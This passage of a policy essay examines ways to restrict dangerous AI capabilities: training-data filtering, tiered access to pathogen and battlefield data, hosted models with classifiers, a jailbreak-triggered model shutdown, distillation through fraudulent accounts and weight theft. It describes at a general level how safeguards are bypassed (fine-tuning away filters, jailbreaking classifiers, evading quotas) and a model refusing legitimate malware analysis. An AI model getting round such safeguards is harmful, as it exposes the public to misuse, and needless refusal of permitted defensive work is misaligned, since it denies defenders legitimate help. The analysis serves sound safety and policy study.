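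Tying the ban to funding would make it easier to defend in court, since the government has more freedom to set conditions on its own money than to restrict private citizens' speech. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that reached beyond the programme the government was paying for. The ban would also miss developers at home and abroad who receive no federal money, so the spoiler problem would remain. And "potential combat applications" could cover much ordinary research, since software that helps a drone find a soldier is closely related to software that helps it find a lost hiker.

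A report commissioned by the US State Department recommended making it a crime to publish the inner workings of some AI systems. EFF, the digital rights group, objected that governments and employers already use algorithms to make decisions about people, and that a ban would stop those people from finding out how the systems work. It argued that openness makes tampering and bias easier to spot, and that the law should regulate uses of AI instead. This argument is strong for software that helps a judge decide on bail, but less convincing for a method of breaking encryption, because an attacker abroad can ignore any rule about use and the main protection is giving defenders time to replace the encryption.

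## Filtering or withholding training data

When a developer filters dangerous material out of its own training set, it limits only the model trained on that set, and the material may stay on the public internet. A data holder that decides not to publish a dangerous dataset limits every model that outsiders might train, but can still use the data itself. The two measures are connected for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads a filtered model and has the missing data can teach the model what its developer left out.

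### How a filter works

Most leading laboratories filter their training data in some form, according to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They say little about it, however. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed the laboratories' public statements, they found no precise account of what anyone had removed or how well it had worked. They built a filter of their own for text related to biological weapons, and documented each step:

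1. **Flag.** A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. About 92% of documents passed in this way.
2. **Review.** A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads each flagged document and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous.
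3. **Remove.** The developer drops documents that score above a threshold. To keep the amount of science roughly constant, it can replace them with flagged documents that the classifier cleared.
4. **Train.** The developer trains the model from scratch on what remains.
5. **Test.** The developer compares the model with a twin trained on unfiltered data, on both dangerous and ordinary subjects.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, because it processed only the flagged documents. A developer that wants a stricter filter can skip the review and remove everything the blocklist flags. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the main part of training, which removed 8.42% of the documents. For a shorter final phase, they tried both versions. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents, and the blocklist with review removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared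 nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged.

### The two error rates

A filter can keep a dangerous document or remove a harmless one. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a million biology papers, 1,000 of them dangerous. Its blocklist flags 95% of the dangerous papers and 8% of the harmless ones. A classifier then reviews the flagged papers and removes 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

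| Filter | Dangerous papers caught | Dangerous papers missed | Harmless papers lost | Harmless papers lost per dangerous paper caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | 950 | 50 | 79,920 | 84 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 855 | 145 | 3,996 | 4.7 |

The review keeps 75,924 more harmless papers but lets through 95 more dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a few dangerous papers can do if they get through. If five papers report the same dangerous finding and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 23% with the blocklist alone (1 − 0.95⁵) and 54% with the review (1 − 0.855⁵). A model may not learn much from a single paper, but a developer worried about a handful of specific findings has a reason to filter too much.

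The losses also depend on how rare the dangerous papers are. If only 100 of the million were dangerous, the same blocklist would remove about 842 harmless papers for each dangerous one it caught.

Rathi and Radford propose filtering tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, instead of whole documents. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a developer that discards the whole document also loses good material.

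### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on sensitive but fairly harmless biology. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

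On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Developers add those earlier safeguards after training to suppress knowledge that the model still has. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best of them, but had no effect on the filtered models. Honest customers often fine-tune models, so they could remove a safeguard by accident.

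The resistance to fine-tuning is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that fine-tuning on this scale would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and thought an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. The research dataset they used was a mild stand-in for dangerous data, and it and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering protects an open-weight model mainly in fields where the removed data is hard to collect.

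Filtering also fails when a user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models each one with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with such a search engine could often find the material without a model, although a novice might still need help to understand it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood every attack.

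A company that hosts its model could use the same weakness to its advantage by training a filtered model for everyone and attaching a library of sensitive material only for users it trusts.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive without knowing anything precise, whereas a laboratory procedure depends on details that appear in few documents. They also tried to teach models false biology, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with the subject.

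These results all come from fairly small models that were weaker than others of their size. Thinking Machines calls filtering an open research question, because a more capable model might work out by general reasoning what the filter removed.

Filtering may be especially ineffective for a model that finds software flaws, because much of its skill comes from understanding how programs work, which it could learn from ordinary code. A company that filtered out descriptions of attacks might make the model much less useful to defenders without stopping it from finding flaws. The company has a better case for keeping its own dataset private, particularly if the dataset includes flaws with working attacks, which would be expensive for anyone else to assemble.

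### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering training data as the usual safeguard for AI models of genetic material. The best-known case is Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans.

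*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the ability lost through filtering, and that the model already held some relevant information internally. The regained ability carried over easily to closely related species but much less to distant relatives. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, because the viral data are public. It adds that general-purpose language models can help people remove such safeguards, so lack of skill is becoming a weaker barrier.

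Nobody knew how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it was hard to judge how much ability had come back. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of proteins, the molecules that genes encode, both with and without viral proteins in the data. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and the larger unfiltered ones were much better than the smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that gain, with a wide margin of error, but 99% of the gain on other proteins. So the filter reduced ability mainly on viral proteins, and reduced it more in larger models.

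Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though even a thousandfold increase would keep it below $80,000. They also caution that they measured how well the models predicted proteins, and that no test yet converts such scores into a risk of harm. They advise controlling access to the models or the data as well as filtering the data, and they withheld their own weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code.

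### Tiered access to biological data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, have the most detailed plan for controlling the data. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What it covers, in outline | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | Nothing, though the holder may monitor use |
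| BDL-1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | An account, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data linking animal viruses to traits such as which species they infect | A verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data linking human viruses to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval for the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of possible pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

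Data in the top two levels would stay in trusted research environments. Approved scientists send their programs to these secure computer systems, and only checked results can leave. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers in England study health records this way. Scientists could not take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, since the weights would contain much of the information the rules protect.

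In the American version of the plan, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. They would cover only new data and would not apply to a pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

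The general idea has wide support. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing some biological data as strictly as health records. But the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes what they endorsed as an "entreaty" to prevent misuse of AI, so their endorsement does not commit them to these five levels.

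The plan might cause delays in an emergency. A writer at the University of Virginia who admires the plan wondered, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. The exemption for outbreaks helps only after officials have recognised one, but scientists most need to share data freely while they are still finding out what they face. An exemption that began automatically with the first reported cluster of unexplained illness would be safer for public health, though easier to abuse.

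Delay is also a problem in ordinary times. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, already screens requests for human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that its committees can take months, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Their proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to fix these problems, but would need money and staff to work.

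The levels might also be in the wrong places. They are based on the assumption that a model needs data about a virus's behaviour to predict it, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already do well with genetic sequences alone. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, says nobody yet knows whether controls can be limited to human pathogens or must cover much more. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing a family of viruses from the training data mostly affected a model's skill with that family, which suggests that narrow controls could work. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such controls should cover whole families, since a model can learn about one species from its close relatives. Maiwald and colleagues' finding isn't fully independent support for the plan, because Maiwald and another senior member of that team also helped write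 it.

The plan would not restrict data that is already published, including the viral genomes that people can use to retrain Evo 2. It would matter more for future measurements of how viruses behave, which take laboratories and money to produce. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or the same data could appear on a foreign website.

Two related proposals rely on managed access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would set levels of access to the finished tools, so it could cover a tool trained on already public data, provided that the developer had not released the weights. A memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) calls for the US government to build shared systems for managed access, and argues that such controls make it safe to open data. This is a useful answer to scientists who fear losing access, because a laboratory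 that would otherwise keep a sensitive dataset to itself might share it if it could check who was using it.

### Who holds battlefield data

Military data are already restricted in this way. To recognise a tank from the air, a model needs many labelled pictures of tanks, preferably partly hidden, damaged or seen through smoke. Few organisations can collect these outside a war. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that systems trained on the data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets. The ministry has an interest in advertising the platform, so the 70%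 figure deserves some caution.

Ukraine has widened access to its military data in stages. In January 2026 it opened a secure "Dataroom", built with the American software company Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies could train their models (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). In March the defence minister announced access for allies, and in August Britain became the first foreign government to join Avengers AI Labs. The British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. They will work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the release of footage to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

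In return, Britain offers help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. Ukraine therefore gains more by sharing the footage on agreed terms than by publishing it or keeping it all. Publishing it would give Russia the same footage, including a record of what Ukrainian drones can and cannot capture.

These terms protect the footage better than the models trained on it. A British company that trains a target-recognition model on the platform will want to put it in a drone, so the model has to leave the secure system even though the footage stays. An enemy can then shoot down the drone and examine the model. The data's purpose can also change. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* says that the first trial will use Ukrainian data in a sensor system to protect a British defence site from spies and protesters. Many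 people who would help Ukraine find Russian tanks might object to that use.

Ukraine's controls also cannot stop others from collecting their own data. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reported that Russia's defence ministry has built a similar platform and that more than 40 organisations have joined it. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and may exaggerate, but Russia could certainly film the same war. Private companies also hold footage. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that a company called Enabled Intelligence would train drone software on 500,000 hours of it. Withholding battlefield data is therefore more likely to hinder armed groups and states that have not fought such a war than the opponent in that war.

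### Personal data in commercial models

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that governments are guarding the wrong data. Policy on AI and weapons has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and on limiting computing power and the release of model weights, while armies already use AI to watch people and choose targets. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that relied on personal data and, they write, facilitated a large civilian death toll in Gaza.

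None of the three is a commercial general-purpose model, but the argument is that commercial models could spread the same ability. Companies train their models on personal information they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. Some of it remains in the model, and outsiders can extract pieces of it by asking questions, without having the weights. An enemy state could then use a publicly sold model to learn about the people whose data went into it, or to help pick targets among them. Methods for making a model forget particular people are unreliable, and some expose the data they were supposed to erase.

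Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to treat personal data in the training sets of commercial models as a security risk. A 2024 American order restricted sales of bulk personal data to hostile countries, but not sales of models trained on that data, so they would extend limits on data transfers to cover the models too. They also want military AI to have a traceable supply chain, and suggest that armies may need models built separately from commercial ones.

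Khlaaf and colleagues have a strong case that a government that thinks a dataset too sensitive to sell to a rival should not ignore a model from which the rival can recover parts of it. But they do not measure how much a commercial model adds for a state that can already buy personal data, intercept telephone calls and search social media. Such a model may add little to the risk from a well-equipped intelligence service but more to the risk from a militia.

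Filtering would also miss an important source of personal information, the web pages a model reads while it is running. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which someone linked camera glasses to a face-recognition service, found web pages about strangers, and had a language model infer their names and jobs. The model got this information from the pages, much as O'Brien's filtered models got their answers from the abstracts. Removing every name from its training data would not have prevented this, but limits on the face-recognition service might have.

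## Keeping a model on the maker's servers

A maker that hosts its model can let people use it without giving them a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and made an early case for it. The paper argues that releasing only some information about a model rarely limits people to harmless uses, because the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive answers. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but people who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

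### What a host can control

Shevlane compares hosting to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The maker sets limits on use, such as who may have an account and what they may ask. It also has to stop users from retraining or rebuilding the model to escape those limits. OpenAI's GPT-3, offered over the internet from 2020, was an early example. OpenAI allowed some uses (picking keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case (writing social media posts).

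| Control | What the host does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checks who customers are and why they want the model | Customers can lie, or lose control of their accounts |
| Refusal | Blocks a request or sends it to a weaker model | Harmful and harmless requests can look identical |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns across many requests | Users can divide a task between accounts or suppliers |
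| Bans | Closes accounts | Users can open new ones |
| Regional blocks | Turns away customers in some countries, or companies owned there | Resellers and false addresses |
| Withdrawal | Turns the model off | Honest users lose it too |

Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused service to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. Moonshot's alleged use of fraudulent accounts suggests that determined users can get around these restrictions.

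Hosting can also provide some of the benefits of open weights. Customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the maker's servers, and researchers can study the inside of the model by sending the maker a program to run and getting back the results. But Shevlane thought running the servers might be too expensive for many university laboratories. A self-driving car also can't depend on a constant internet connection, so its maker has to put the software in the car.

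### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that closely resembles the flaw-finding model in this reference, and said it would not offer the model to the public. A draft had already leaked through human error and a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

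Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction justified (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

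On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 partners were therefore a tiny fraction of the defenders who could have used the model, although fixing widely used software also protects people without access.

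By then the partners had found the 10,000 flaws that Fasano and colleagues later cited, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. A longer head start helps defenders less if they spend most of it waiting for those steps. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived about three months after that forecast. This is only one company, but the timing suggests that hosts should plan for the short end of their estimates.

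### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the defenders who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic said both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable 5, separate classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards.

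Fable 5 has the dangerous skill, and Anthropic relies on the classifiers to keep the public from using it, whereas filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning the skill. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards for a range of harmful tasks. They found none, though the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concedes that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It hopes to make them so slow and expensive that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

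The hard part is telling attackers from defenders, since both look for flaws. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised practice attacks, turning a flaw into a working attack, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
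| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying how malicious software works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic is applying the idea of marginal risk to single requests here. Fable 5 is allowed to find a flaw only if other widely available models could find it too. Defenders without special access therefore gain little from Fable 5's greater skill at finding flaws.

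The classifiers block many low-risk requests because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will usually still be blocked. A wider margin also blocks more harmless requests, and Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's.

Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An average doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions fall on users. If one session in 25 concerned security, biology or chemistry, the classifiers could interrupt all of those sessions and still affect only 4% of the total. A security analyst could then see notices all day, even if most users, such as novelists, never saw one.

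The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a refusal from the time of an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Its writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help explain a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The worm was targeting Claude Code, which refused to discuss it. Anthropic later listed this kind of analysis as benign, but in October it still warned unverified users that the classifiers might interrupt work on malicious software. The extra blocking makes attacks harder, but a defender in an emergency may not have seven working days to apply for an exemption.

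### The June 2026 shutdown

The American government intervened three days after Fable 5 became public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to prompt the model that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it amounted to "a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts.

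Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The letter required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone within hours.

The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to sort its users by nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many customers use their own software to send requests automatically, perhaps on behalf of thousands of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that companies might have to trace every internal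 tool, sales platform and automated agent that could pass a foreign worker's request to a controlled model.

The order therefore took the models away from defenders as well as possible attackers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries, when Anthropic had been preparing to give more businesses access. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and other Claude models, which the order did not cover.

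The decision drew several kinds of criticism. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, or extreme caution about national security. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, expected the decision to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's marketing, arguing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

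Anthropic and the government negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The more dangerous version came back first, which makes sense if the main question is who has access. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

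### What Anthropic found and changed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the company's tests of the Amazon report, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the answers that led to the shutdown gave attackers almost nothing new.

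Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Its comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. It is weaker evidence of whether someone could have taken the same technique further, which the government had more reason to worry about. Still, officials could have run the same comparison before the order. That would have taken some computing time and perhaps a few days, a much smaller burden than the disruption.

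Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and says the remaining cases may produce information too vague to help an attacker. Even a 1% failure rate would be a problem if people could try without limit. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A host can notice the failed attempts and close the account, whereas someone running downloaded weights can keep trying in private. Much of the value of a hosted model's filter therefore depends on the host's monitoring.

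The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Defenders lost the model for almost three weeks and got back a more restrictive version because of a result that weaker models could apparently match. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that nobody had settled how to judge the next jailbreak.

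Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for that purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores.

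Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores 0 because every security scanner can already find it. By that reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably score 0 or close to it. That result is sensible if Anthropic's tests were sound, but Anthropic is not the ideal author of the scale, because the government has just shut down its product. One useful protection against leniency in the draft is that reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

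### Whether access is an export

The shutdown also raised the question of how American export rules apply to hosted models, which matters well beyond Anthropic. The rules were written for things that move from one country to another, such as machines, blueprints and files. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the server, so the user gets access to the capability without possessing the technology, as Tech Policy Press points out.

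Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public notice or consultation, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country, although the rule it cited covers only military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

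Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers and access to it. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology. They also fall under the "deemed export" rule, which covers showing controlled technology to foreigners in the United States. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

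The answers could themselves count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop something the rules already control, such as tools for cyberattacks. This theory would fit a narrow order against dangerous answers, but the letter named the two models and did not specify any kinds of answers.

Under a 2016 export-control rule, briefly seeing a controlled item does not necessarily count as a "release" of the technology, and neither does merely potential access to it. The US government has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend those controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

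The government's best answer may be that a user who can extract a model's abilities, a process called distillation, has received more than a service. *Harvard Law Review* replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the translated version of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to the source code that programmers write. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers, who extract nothing, but less so for a company that sends millions of requests to train a rival model. A rule against that conduct would be easier to defend than a rule against all foreigners.

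Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, set out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument about the law's purpose, but the department still has to follow the wording of the statute and its own regulations.

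Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that a model's answers are informational materials, which another export law protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, every American host has to plan for the possibility of another letter. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, made a similar point in a public post, quoted by CyberScoop, about "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

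### How a hosted capability escapes

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model without its classifiers, monitoring or account checks. In 2024 the American research institute RAND proposed what is now the best-known scale for rating protection against such theft, with five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's researchers thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth. Anthropic tightened its protection of weights in May 2025, designing the new standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover states that specifically targeted the company.

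A hosted model's answers are mostly text, which takes up little space, so the host can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to copy out a model the size of Inkling. That gives the security team time to notice a theft, provided that nobody can physically remove a disk or change the limit.

Insiders are harder to stop, because some employees need access to do their jobs. A company can limit access to a few people, require two people to approve sensitive actions, and record what each employee with access does. The June order more crudely excluded every foreign employee, which would have removed many trustworthy people and left any disloyal American with the same access as before. Hosts also rent computers from other companies. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which probably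 means it has to trust more people and machines.

Someone who steals a vetted customer's login can use a restricted model without touching the weights. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets out the rules of its scheme for vetting security professionals, therefore sets requirements for customers too. By 15 December 2026, members at the basic level must stop using API keys, the long passwords that software uses to connect to a model, and adopt a form of login that resists fake websites. Until then, their keys expire every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

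A developer can distill a model without stealing it, by collecting a large number of its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use. The campaign it later attributed to Alibaba was more than nine times as large, at 151 million exchanges. If these were spread evenly over three months, they came to about 1.6 million a day. With a quota of 1,000 requests per account per day, 1,600 accounts would have been enough.

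Quotas alone therefore do little against a company that can create accounts in bulk, and lower quotas would hurt businesses that use the model heavily. Checking identities makes each false account more expensive. Fable 5's classifiers send suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the rival trains on that model's answers instead. Anthropic also stores all business traffic with its strongest models for 30 days, which helps it find campaigns that it couldn't detect from a single request.

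All these figures come from Anthropic, and they show how many exchanges took place but not how much ability the rivals gained. A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy, and a developer that can train on millions of answers already has considerable skill of its own. The greater concern for misuse is that the rival can publish the distilled model's weights without the original's safeguards, giving anyone who downloads them part of a capability that the maker had kept on its own servers.

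### The November 2026 pause

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

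Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and on making models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable. Lotz (2026) reported these plans and Amodei's proposals for legislation in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

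In June Anthropic had considered its filters strong enough for a public launch. It could decide in November that they were too weak for the next launch without contradicting itself, because a more capable model makes each failure more harmful. If a successful jailbreak of the new model would do twice as much damage, the filters have to let through half as many jailbreaks to keep the expected harm the same.

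The pause costs Anthropic sales, which is some evidence of sincerity. But it concerns general release, so Anthropic's staff and vetted customers could still use a new model. It also doesn't bind OpenAI, Google or the developers of open-weight models, so the spoiler problem remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A pause for better filters does make a similar assumption, that good enough filters are possible. If they aren't, Anthropic will have to choose between a long restriction and a riskier release.

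### Who gets access

Somebody has to choose who can use a hosted model, and at present AI companies mostly do this themselves. OpenAI has a system similar to Anthropic's and gives vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security companies, which used to compete on talent and data, now also compete for permission to use these models.

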